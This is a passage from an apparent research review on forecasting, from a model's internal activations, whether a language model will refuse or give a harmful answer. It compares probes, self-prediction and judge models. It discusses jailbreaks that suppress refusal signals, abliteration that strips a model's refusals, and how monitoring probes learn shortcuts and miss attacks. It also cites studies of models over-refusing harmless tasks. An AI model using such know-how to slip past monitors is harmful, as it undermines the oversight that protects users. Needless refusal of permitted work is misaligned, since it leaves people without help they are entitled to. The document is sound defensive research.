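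Gao's text-based forecast is a much stronger baseline for a probe. It combined the words of the prompt with three predictions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, several times larger than the model under study. The activation probe still caught 11 percentage points more refusals at the stricter threshold, but only 4 points more at the looser one.

The advantage of probes over text also varies between models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked three small models factual questions, many of them about events after the models' training data ended. For the questions a model didn't answer correctly, a probe predicted whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer. The probe was more accurate than the best forecast from the question's text and category by 16.3 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. For Llama 3.2 3B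 the margin was 2.2 points, which is within the noise. Llama refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it couldn't answer correctly, so the year in a question was enough to predict most of its refusals.

In principle, a classifier that reads the full prompt could always predict refusals as well as the probe. As Gao points out, a fixed model computes its activations from the prompt, so they can't contain anything about a coming refusal that the prompt doesn't already determine. The probe's practical advantage is that the model has already interpreted the request, which a small text classifier would have to learn to do from far fewer examples than the model was trained on.

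### Models as forecasters of their own refusals

Another option is to ask the model whether it will refuse. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) gave four models 300 requests on subjects such as weapons, drugs and fraud, each worded three ways. The requests ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation that did not include the prediction.

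| Model | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 |

*d′* is the gap between refused and answered requests in standard deviations, and the values in the table correspond to AUROCs of about 0.96 to 0.99. Llama's predictions separated the two kinds of request about as well as the Claude models' did, but Llama predicted refusal far too often. Even on requests it almost always answered, its predictions were right only 69% of the time.

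Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Most of these had three recorded responses, two of one kind and one of the other, so always predicting the more common response would have been right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Llama did no better than that, while the Claude models did slightly better.

Confidence ratings helped with some models. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest rating, which it did for 85% of its predictions, it was right 98.3% of the time. But GPT-5.2 gave the highest rating to 80% of its wrong predictions, so its ratings gave little warning of errors.

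A model could predict its refusals well by judging how harmful a request looks, without any self-knowledge. Gondil sorted the requests into five levels of harm. The models refused 57% of the "likely harmful" requests, which made up a sixth of the total, and almost none of the "borderline" ones. If they also refused every clearly harmful request and answered all of the milder ones, a simple rule that predicts refusal for the top two levels would be right about 93% of the time, which matches Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy.

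*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a model has to predict its own behavior better than an equally informed outside model can. Gondil didn't include such a comparison. *Looking Inward* (2024), which proposed the test, found that models predicted themselves better than outside models did on some tasks but not on others. For example, Llama 70B had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hints or follow-up questions would sway its answers. It learned to do so with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o learned to predict Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy. For some properties of longer responses, models predicting themselves did no better than guessing the most common behavior.

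A useful forecast doesn't have to come from introspection, but asking the model for one requires an extra call, which a probe doesn't need.

### Why refusal is an easy target

Refusals are common in test sets because researchers choose prompts that provoke them. Llama-3.2-3B refused about half of Gao's requests, and ChatGPT refused nearly a third of Reuter and Schulze's test questions. A probe can therefore learn from hundreds of examples of each outcome.

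Refusals are also easy to label, and doing so takes much less judgment than labeling harm. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists several methods, including searching for phrases such as "I cannot", running a free classifier and using a judge model. Even a simple word-based classifier recognized ChatGPT's refusals with about 91% accuracy.

Probes predicted refusals better than the questions' text did, but they added 3 percentage points or less when predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly. Kazei's explanation is that refusing is something the model itself does, whereas the correctness of an answer depends on facts outside the model.

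The main reason, though, is probably that the opening words of a response usually determine whether it is a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained models with those of the same models before that training, and found much larger differences at the first few tokens of a response than at later ones. When a model without safety training was made to begin with words such as "I cannot", the rest of its response was usually safe. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that the first refusal token typically comes within the first 20 tokens of a response.

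*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three causes for this pattern. People tend to put a rejection first, so the training examples they write do too. Training methods penalize large changes to the original model, which favors changing only a few tokens. And a model generates each token based on the ones before it, so changing the opening is an efficient way to change the rest.

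A refusal probe therefore only has to predict the model's next few words. Kazei showed this for Qwen3-1.7B, whose refusals nearly all began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The probe had an AUROC of 0.944. It read the final layer at the last token of the prompt, which is the vector the model converts into probabilities for its first word. Kazei applied the same conversion to the probe's weights to find which words the probe was sensitive to. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", which fits Kazei's description that the probe "reads the opener the model is about to emit".

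Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, do without a trained probe and compare the probabilities of different openings. They add short openings to the prompt, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't provide help on that" and "Of course, let's work through this step by step". They then calculate how likely the model would be to write each one. The score for a prompt *x* is

s(x) = ℓ_refuse(x) − ℓ_agree(x)

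where each ℓ is the average log-probability per token over a set of openings:

ℓ_refuse(x) = (1/|R|) Σ_{r in R} (1/|r|) Σ_{t in r} log p(t | x, earlier tokens of r)

Here *R* is the set of refusal openings, |R| is the number of openings, and |r| is the number of tokens in opening *r*. ℓ_agree uses the same formula with a set of agreeing openings. Averaging per token keeps long openings from scoring lower just because they are long. Suppose each set has one opening, and the model gives each refusal token a probability of 0.6 and each agreement token a probability of 0.05. Then ℓ_refuse is −0.51, ℓ_agree is −3.00, and the score is 2.49. A positive score means the model leans toward refusing.

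The model can reuse its computation on the prompt, so the extra computation is usually no more than producing one token requires. Yang and colleagues find good openings for a model by building them token by token from a few dozen example prompts, keeping the ones whose probability differs most between harmful and harmless prompts.

As a detector of harmful prompts, the method had an average F1 of 79% to 86% across the eight models tested. It did better on every model than a classifier trained on the model's hidden states, and came close to the 83% to 87% achieved by asking each model outright whether the prompt was harmful. However, these results measure how well the scores matched the prompts' labels, rather than whether the models went on to refuse. If a model leans toward answering a harmful request, a low score counts as an error, even though it may correctly predict what the model will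 do.

Models can be trained to decide later whether to refuse. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request before it produces the token that determines whether it will help. The effect of training then extends over the whole assessment and peaks near that token. Deciding later would probably make the model's refusals harder to predict from the prompt state.

### What a refusal forecast misses

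Many responses are neither full refusals nor full answers. Reuter and Schulze expected to sort responses into two categories but ended up with eight. They counted 646 responses as refusals, but only 346 of these rejected the request outright. In another 215, ChatGPT answered a related but more acceptable question. In 21, it disavowed an answer but still gave it. Even if a probe had correctly predicted these 21 "refusals", treating them as safe would have let through responses that contained what the user wanted.

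Accuracy can depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. Gondil counted partial refusals, such as declining one thing and offering another, as refusals. When only full refusals counted, accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%. Llama's accuracy barely changed because it rarely gave partial refusals.

An opening that sounds like a refusal doesn't guarantee one either. Kazei took questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly and altered the model's internal state to make it begin with refusal wording. It did so almost every time, but only about 30% of the responses were refusals. In most of the others, the model went on to answer the question. Forcing the opening words without altering the internal state gave about the same result. The model's natural refusals were more consistent, so the mismatch is mainly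 a problem when someone tries to cause refusals by controlling the first words.

A model can also comply with a harmful request without giving an attacker anything useful, as in the earlier ransomware example, so treating every predicted compliance as a warning of harm would raise false alarms. A refusal doesn't show that the request was dangerous, either. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) studies models that decline harmless tasks, such as translating a text or identifying its sentiment, when the text is about something sensitive.

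The largest gap concerns innocent requests that get bad answers. Kazei's test had 784 ordinary questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. A perfect refusal probe would have separated the 147 refusals from the other 637 responses, but 63% of those 637 were wrong. Most mistakes about films and history are harmless, though a mistake about the dose of a child's medicine may not be. A refusal probe would correctly predict an answer in both cases, so its prediction wouldn't distinguish the harmful mistake from the harmless one.

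## How well can a harmful response be predicted from the prompt state?

Response probes can often predict, before the model writes anything, whether judge models will label the finished response harmful. In the best-controlled test described here, their AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 across four models. The models in that test were set to give essentially the same response to the same prompt every time. When a model chooses its tokens at random, as chat systems usually do, chance limits the accuracy of any prediction from the prompt state.

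### A test on unseen requests

Li and colleagues gave 1,000 prompts to each of four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Half of the prompts contained a harmful request from HarmBench, a public collection for testing whether models refuse. Each model generated up to 512 tokens per response, always selecting the most probable next token. Four judge models classified each response, which counted as harmful if at least three labeled it unsafe.

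The probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of the prompt, at a layer fixed beforehand. Li and colleagues divided the 1,000 prompts into five groups. The prompts contained only 700 distinct requests, so they kept all copies of a request in the same group. They trained the probe on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. To decide how heavily to penalize large weights, they split the training groups again, so the test prompts did not affect that choice.

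| Model | Harmful responses (of 1,000) | AUROC, all requests (95% interval) | AUROC, harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 0.983 (0.967–0.995) | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 0.889 (0.807–0.947) | 0.850 |
| Mistral-7B | 174 | 0.899 (0.859–0.932) | 0.810 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 0.938 (0.904–0.966) | 0.898 |

Three of the four models each gave only about 50 harmful responses, so a few cases can change the result. Each of Llama's 49 counts for about 2 percentage points of the AUROC, and some may be answers to copies of the same request.

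The last column matters most, because a probe can do well on the full set just by telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose all 49 of Llama's harmful responses came from the 500 harmful requests. A probe that detected harmful requests perfectly, and nothing else, would rank those 49 above the 500 responses to harmless requests and level with the other 451. Its AUROC would be

(500 + 451/2) / 951 = 0.76

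On Mistral, which gave 174 harmful responses, the same probe would reach 0.80. If tested only on harmful requests, it would reach 0.5 on any model, because it would give every request the same score.

The response probes did much better than 0.5 there, so they must be detecting more than whether a request is harmful. But their performance varies widely between models. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate on harmful requests would catch about 86% of Llama's harmful responses and only 34% of Mistral's.

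These forecasts may not require access to the model's internal state. Some kinds of harmful request succeed much more often than others. In Larsen's experiment, which took 385 of its 876 prompts from HarmBench, requests involving copyright had a compliance rate of 45.9%, the highest of any category. A text classifier that recognized such topics might also do well at predicting which harmful requests succeed, and Li and colleagues report no such baseline for their response probes.

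### Ways to get a misleading score

Li and colleagues ran this test after auditing their earlier probes, which had the problems with item numbers and repeated requests described above. To check for shortcuts during the audit, they replaced words in 820 prompts with synonyms. The probes passed, with AUROC falling by only 0.7 percentage points. But the check couldn't have detected the item-number shortcut, because the rewording left those numbers in place.

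With both problems fixed, AUROC rose for Llama (from 0.866 to 0.983) and Gemma (from 0.922 to 0.938) but fell for Qwen3 (from 0.895 to 0.889) and Mistral (from 0.929 to 0.899). The earlier scores are from the best probes trained directly on response labels. The new test also changed the labels and put the prompts in the chat format that the model was trained on. Without that format, the new Llama probe reached only 0.808. The format changes the model's responses as well as its activations, so the old and new probes were predicting different behavior. The difference in their scores therefore doesn't measure how much the shortcuts had helped.

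Response length can also be a proxy for harm. In the part of the audit that varied the persona in a conversation, a classifier that used only the length of Llama's response predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the probe. Length was less predictive on the other three models (0.64 to 0.71), but the probe outperformed it only on Mistral, by 0.025.

A probe that reads the prompt state has no access to the response, but it can still rely on the response's likely length. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes on the prompt state that predicted response length. If refusals are short and harmful answers are long, such a probe would appear to predict harm but would miss a harmful answer of one sentence.

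A weak baseline can also make a probe look valuable. Li and colleagues' earlier probes had an average AUROC about 0.4 higher than a list of 16 text patterns used to detect refusals in the finished response, but the list did worse than guessing. The largest gap, 0.611, was on Qwen3-8B, where a probe scored 0.923 and the list 0.312. Reversing the list's classifications would have raised its AUROC to 0.688 and cut the gap to 0.235.

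The probes lost this advantage when compared with judge models that read the responses. The probes averaged 0.83 and the judges 0.84, even though Li and colleagues had chosen the best of three probe types for each model after seeing the results.

Simple coding errors had similar effects. In one comparison of how well a probe and a judge identified harmful requests, the judge's scores had the wrong sign, so its AUROC was 0.150 and the probe appeared to lead by 0.818. With the sign corrected, the judge's AUROC was 0.938 and the probe's lead was 0.030.

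### How reliable are the labels?

All of these results depend on judge models to decide which responses were harmful. Researchers often measure agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here *a* is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of responses, but chance would have produced about 71%, so kappa was 0.62.

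In Li and colleagues' audit, three judges had an average pairwise kappa of only 0.44 on sycophancy, defined here as giving in to a user's pressure over several turns. Two large general-purpose models agreed well with each other (0.80), but Llama-Guard, a smaller model trained to classify unsafe text, agreed poorly with both (0.24 and 0.28). The two large models may be right, or they may share a mistake. Li and colleagues included figures for agreement with human labels in an earlier draft but withdrew them because they could no longer find the completed label sheets.

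*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared judge models with human annotators at Microsoft, who labeled 1,250 prompts and the responses of two GPT models for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. GPT-5 judged the prompts well. On the responses, only 23% of the harms it flagged matched the human labels, and it found only 48% of the harms the annotators had marked. For DeepSeek V3.1, these rates were 39% and 32%. Common causes of error were educational explanations of a sensitive subject and alarming words in harmless text.

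Errors on this scale would make a probe's AUROC almost meaningless. GPT-5's rates correspond to about 70 correct flags, 233 false flags and 76 misses in 5,000 judgments. A probe that reproduced the human labels perfectly would score an AUROC of only about 0.61 when tested against GPT-5's labels. To get close to 1.0, a probe would also have to predict GPT-5's mistakes.

The labels in Li and colleagues' main test are probably much better than those in Hu and colleagues' data. Most of the harm in Hu and colleagues' data was mild, whereas HarmBench requests are blatantly harmful, which usually makes it easier to tell a refusal from a harmful answer. Requiring three votes out of four also removes many errors that judges make independently, but not errors they share.

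### Other forecasts of the finished response

Several other studies have predicted the response rather than the harmfulness of the request. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, tested SafeSwitch, the two-stage method described earlier. It multiplies two forecasts:

p(harmful response) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

A request with a 90% chance of being harmful and a 20% chance of compliance would get a score of 18%, the product of the two. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes that read the last few layers at the end of the prompt had an F1 above 85%. The two-stage version beat a single direct forecast by at least 4 points.

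The probes were least accurate on environmental crimes, financial advice and the promotion of religion, which were the kinds of harmful request the model answered most often. This is a serious weakness, because a forecast of harm is most useful when the model is likely to comply. The probes also missed harmful requests hidden among harmless ones, and wrongly flagged questions about historical events and violent games.

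In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) predicted which of 10,800 jailbreak attempts would succeed. Their accuracy was at least 80% on three models and 70% on two others, but mean accuracy on unfamiliar types of attempt was typically below 70%. Every attempt contained a harmful request and half of the test cases succeeded, so a predictor that only recognized harmful requests would have been 50% accurate.

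Some outcomes can barely be predicted from the prompt state. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tested whether probes could predict if models that reason before answering would end up agreeing with a user's suggestion. Probes at the last token of the prompt were right only 55% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, and accuracy improved once the reasoning had begun.

The activations at the last token can also lack information that the model computed earlier in the prompt. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained probes like SafeSwitch's on plainly worded requests and found that they missed many jailbreaks. Signs of danger often appeared in the activations at earlier tokens. Flagging a prompt whenever any single token scored high caused too many false alarms, but a model of how the activations changed over the prompt caught many of the missed jailbreaks without too many false alarms.

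### What the prompt state could contain

A response probe may succeed simply by predicting refusals. A safe response to a harmful request is usually a refusal, so a refusal probe with its scores reversed would predict harm well. Li and colleagues' score of 0.973 on Llama may largely reflect this overlap. Researchers could check by testing the probe only on requests that the model didn't refuse, where it would have to separate harmful answers from useless or harmless ones.

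The prompt state contains information about more than the response's opening words. Dong and colleagues chose six properties that the first token of a response doesn't reveal, including which animal would appear in a story and which option a model would choose after explaining its reasoning. Their probes predicted all six better than chance on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on one set of prompts also worked on another, though less accurately. When asked to estimate the length of their own responses, the models were much less accurate than the probes.

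Harmful responses could be predictable in the same way, but a probe's success shows only a correlation. To learn how models produce harmful text, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe the effect.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, did this by removing parameters, the fixed numbers that a model acquires in training. They collected harmful responses from models whose safeguards they had disabled. They then scored each parameter *W* by

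I = W × ∂L/∂W

where *L* is the model's loss on a harmful response, a number that rises as the response becomes less probable. Setting *W* to zero changes the loss by roughly −*I*, so a strongly negative score marks a parameter that helps to produce the harmful response. Orgad and colleagues set the parameters with the most negative scores to zero, except for those that were also important for ordinary tasks.

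Orgad and colleagues sharply reduced harmful responses by removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful responses fell even when the model could no longer refuse, and it often wrote incoherent text instead. The models kept most of their other abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests. Parameters identified from malware examples also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

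The altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. Recognizing harm and producing it therefore depend partly on different parameters, so a response probe could detect something that a request probe misses. Because different kinds of harm share parameters, a single probe might also cover several of them. But these parameters are necessary, not sufficient, for harmful responses, and they may have most of their effect while the model is writing. The experiment doesn't show how much they affect the prompt state.

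Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, looked at the moment before the first token. They ran six small models on pairs of prompts that differed by a few words, one harmful and one harmless. They then ran the harmful prompt again, but replaced the activations in one layer with those from the harmless prompt. The effect of a layer was

effect = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_replaced − P_harmless|

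where each *P* is the set of probabilities for the next token, and |…| adds up the differences over the whole vocabulary. If replacing a layer's activations reduced the distance from 1.2 to 0.9, for example, the effect would be 0.3.

The effect was largest in late layers, though it was negative in the final one. It came mainly from the neurons rather than the attention step. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that early layers register the harmfulness of the request and late layers produce the harmful output. This would fit Han and colleagues' finding that probes did best in the last few layers.

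However, the measure covers only the next token, and a safety-trained model usually starts its response to a harmful prompt with a refusal. The layers that make the next token differ between harmful and harmless prompts may therefore be producing refusals rather than harmful text. The study is better evidence about which layers determine how a response begins than about how models write harmful text.

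### The limit set by chance

Even a complete understanding of the prompt state wouldn't make every response predictable, because the same state can lead to different responses. Suppose a prompt leads to a harmful response in 30% of runs, and a probe forecasts harm with probability *p*. Its average squared error is

0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.3)²

The error is smallest at *p* = 0.3, and even then 0.21 remains.

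Chance also limits the AUROC. If prompt *i* has a probability *q_i* of leading to harm, the best possible probe ranks prompts by *q*. Over many runs, its AUROC is

AUROC_max = Σ_i Σ_j q_i(1 − q_j) r_ij / [Σ_i q_i × Σ_j (1 − q_j)]

where *r_ij* is 1 if *q_i* is greater than *q_j*, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 100 prompts each have a 30% chance of harm and 900 have a 1% chance. About 39 responses will be harmful, 30 from the first group and 9 from the second, and the highest AUROC a probe could reach is 0.85. If the 900 prompts were completely safe, the limit would rise to 0.96. In both cases, a probe that flagged the 100 riskier prompts would be wrong about roughly 70 of them.

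Li and colleagues largely avoided this limit by having the models always choose the most probable token. Larsen found that with this setting, a single run of Llama-3.1-8B matched the verdict from repeated runs 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at the highest temperature he tested. The AUROC of 0.983 therefore measures how well a probe can predict a nearly fixed outcome. It would probably be lower for responses sampled at random.

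Responses are much harder to predict for some prompts than for others. In Larsen's experiment, responses to copyright requests were unstable, while responses to self-harm requests almost never changed. A classifier using only simple text features, such as word length and the number of sensitive terms, achieved an AUROC of 0.73 in predicting which prompts would produce unstable responses.

Checking only one response per request also misses rare harmful responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random responses to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

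A probe trained on one response per prompt would learn to classify nearly all of these requests as safe. That prediction is right for a single conversation, but not for a service that receives the same request thousands of times. To predict rare harm, a probe needs labels for how often each prompt leads to harm.

Such labels are expensive to collect by repeated sampling. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) drew 100 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 500 for topics where few queries had produced the unwanted output. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost by altering the model's activations to make harm more common, then correcting for the change:

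q ≈ (1/k) Σ h(x) × P_original(x) / P_altered(x)

The sum runs over *k* responses from the altered model. *h(x)* is 1 if response *x* is harmful and 0 otherwise, and each *P* is the probability that a model writes that response. If 400 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the original model is a thousandth as likely as the altered one to write each of those 400, the estimated risk is 0.04%. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

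Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, even with no intent to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A risk estimate for one wording can therefore be badly wrong for another. A probe trained on such estimates might be more accurate, because it would use the activations for the exact wording the user sent.

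## Is it better to judge the request or the model's own state?

The better choice depends on the purpose of the forecast. Judging the request helps find people who are trying to misuse a model, while forecasting the response helps decide what to block and measure how safely the model behaves. In the domestic violence example from Li and colleagues, the request probe gave 0.998, the response probe gave 0.069, and the model refused, so both probes were right. An operator who saw only the request score might expect a harmful response, and one who saw only the response score wouldn't know that the user had asked for something harmful.

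The two probes read the same activations, at the same layer and token, but gave different scores because one was trained on labels for requests and the other on labels for responses. Reading a model's internal state is therefore not enough to forecast what the model will do, because a probe may detect only what the user wants.

In Li and colleagues' main test, each model received 500 harmful requests. Llama gave 49 harmful responses in total, so even if a request probe had flagged exactly those 500 requests, at most 10% of its flags would have preceded a harmful response. For Mistral, which gave 174, it would have been at most 35%. Treating such flags as forecasts of harm would make both models look far more dangerous than they were. The error matters less when the flags are used to block requests, since blocking a request that the model would have refused anyway changes little for the user.

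### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. This direction is a list of numbers, one per activation, and adding it to the activations makes the model refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the direction also represents harmfulness, as many had assumed.

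Chat systems add formatting tokens after the user's text. When Zhao and colleagues removed these tokens but left the user's text unchanged, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. The formatting tokens seemed to matter for refusal, so the researchers compared the activations at the last token of the user's text with the prompt state, meaning the activations at the last token of the whole prompt.

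They sorted plainly worded requests into four groups, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Harmful requests that the model refused formed one reference cluster, and harmless requests that it answered formed the other. The remaining two groups, in which the model had made a mistake, provided the test:

| Where the activations come from | Harmful requests the model answered were closer to | Harmless requests the model refused were closer to |
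|---|---|---|
| Last token of the user's text | harmful requests it refused | harmless requests it answered |
| Last token of the whole prompt | harmless requests it answered | harmful requests it refused |

The activations grouped by the harmfulness of the request at the end of the user's text, but at the end of the prompt they grouped by what the model was about to do.

The prompt state could still represent harmfulness if the model had misjudged the requests it handled wrongly. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues altered the activations directly. They computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, both at the last token of the user's text. Adding either this direction or a separate refusal direction to the activations for a harmless request made the models refuse it. But the two directions had little in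 common. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular.

Since both directions caused refusals, the researchers needed a task in which they would have opposite effects. They described the user's request to the model, asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". The slides from Zhao and colleagues give two examples:

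| Request | Answer without changes | After changing harmfulness | After adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to "Certainly", as it should if the direction represents harmfulness. The model gave this agreeing answer even though the same change normally produces refusals. Adding the refusal direction didn't make the model call a cake dangerous, so the refusal direction isn't just another measure of harmfulness.

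Zhao and colleagues go further and conclude that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged. The test supports this less strongly, because "No" is both the correct answer for the cake and a word that the refusal direction makes more likely. The model could have kept answering "No" even if its assessment had changed. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't a refusal, since a model that was really refusing would decline to answer. The reply accepted that the direction may work in a shallow way, by making words associated with refusal more likely.

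The separation is useful for catching jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong, so a request probe could catch a harmful prompt even when the model was about to answer it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard on the harmfulness signal. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, it was 75% accurate with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for the judge model Llama Guard 3. But an attacker may be able to weaken both signals. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a training method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the response begins.

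### Models that no longer refuse

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, it should be possible to remove one and keep the other. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested this on 12 small models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models came from four families, each with a base version, an instruction-trained version, and an "abliterated" version. Abliteration removes the refusal direction from a model's weights, so that the model answers requests it would otherwise have refused.

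For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a probe to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The average AUROC for recognizing harmful requests was 0.982, and abliterated models scored within 0.003 of the instruction-trained models they were made from. Results were similar for larger Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters.

A request probe can therefore work equally well on a model that refuses harmful requests and on one that answers them, so an operator can't use it alone to determine which kind of model is running. But it is useful for detecting misuse because it keeps working after an attacker has disabled refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that retraining models to accept harmful requests left the harmfulness signal largely intact.

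Llorente-Saguer also found that a harm direction based on all the tokens of the user's text lay about 73 degrees from the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. This angle is only weak evidence for two separate signals, because each direction still separated harmful from harmless requests well when applied to the other's activations, with AUROCs from 0.91 to above 0.99. Instruction-trained models usually refuse blatantly harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so on ordinary test sets a refusal signal is also a good harm signal. The two signals differ only when the model makes a mistake, so Zhao and colleagues' mismatched groups are more informative.

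### Probes compared with text judges

Judging a request doesn't require activations, because a judge model can read the text. In the earlier work, Li and colleagues compared probes and judges on both requests and responses, and the two scored about the same on responses. All the probes had learned to recognize harmful requests, so their scores on responses measure how well a request probe predicts what the model does.

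| Model | Probe, on requests | Probe, on responses | Judges, on requests | Judges, on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Average AUROC | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The probes' average AUROC was 0.98 for requests but only 0.83 for responses. Their 0.08 lead over the judges on requests also overstates their advantage. Most of it comes from Gemma, and the average lead on the other three models is 0.03. The judges' combined score was the highest that any of the three gave, so one judge's high score for a harmless request could worsen the ranking. The best single judge of requests, ShieldGemma-9B, had an AUROC of 0.965, only 0.018 below the probes. On responses, the probes trailed the best single judge, Granite-Guardian,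 by 0.010.

Li and colleagues chose both the probes and the best single judges after seeing the results, and the prompts still had the flawed item numbers, so neither small gap shows that one method is better. The labels also came from judge models, so a judge lost points whenever it disagreed with the labels, even if it was right. That makes it less remarkable that a request probe almost matched judges that had read the response.

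Text judges did better in a comparison by Llorente-Saguer, who measured how many harmful requests each method caught with false alarms held to 1%:

| Method | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B), reads text | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B), reads text | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Llorente-Saguer's probe, average of 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard, reads activations | 0.959 | 57.6% |
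| ShieldGemma (9B), reads text | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The text judges had an advantage in this comparison because they were several times larger than the probed models and had been trained for this task. Rankings also change between tests. ShieldGemma was the best judge of requests in Li and colleagues' test but the worst method here, and Latent Guard's performance relative to Llama Guard 3 was much better on persuasive jailbreaks than on these plainly worded requests.

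### Request probes that learn the wording

A probe can classify requests accurately without learning what makes them harmful. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were nearly always more than 98% accurate on new requests from the collections they were trained on, but they often failed on other collections. A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged only 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 15.2% of those in AdvBench. No probe in this test flagged more than 44% of the harmful requests from either collection.

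One likely reason is that the collections differ in form as well as in harmfulness. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a set of instructions, so a probe trained to separate them from harmful questions may have learned to tell instructions from questions. It would then classify the harmful instructions in AdvBench as harmless. Llorente-Saguer found that AdvBench requests all end with a full stop and Alpaca requests almost never do, so a classifier using only the final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. He removed the punctuation before training his probes.

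To test how much a request's form affects probes, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama probe still flagged 79% of the altered AdvBench requests. When GPT-4o then reworded the same harmless content, the probe flagged only 4%, so it was reacting mostly to phrasing. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained harmful-sounding words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

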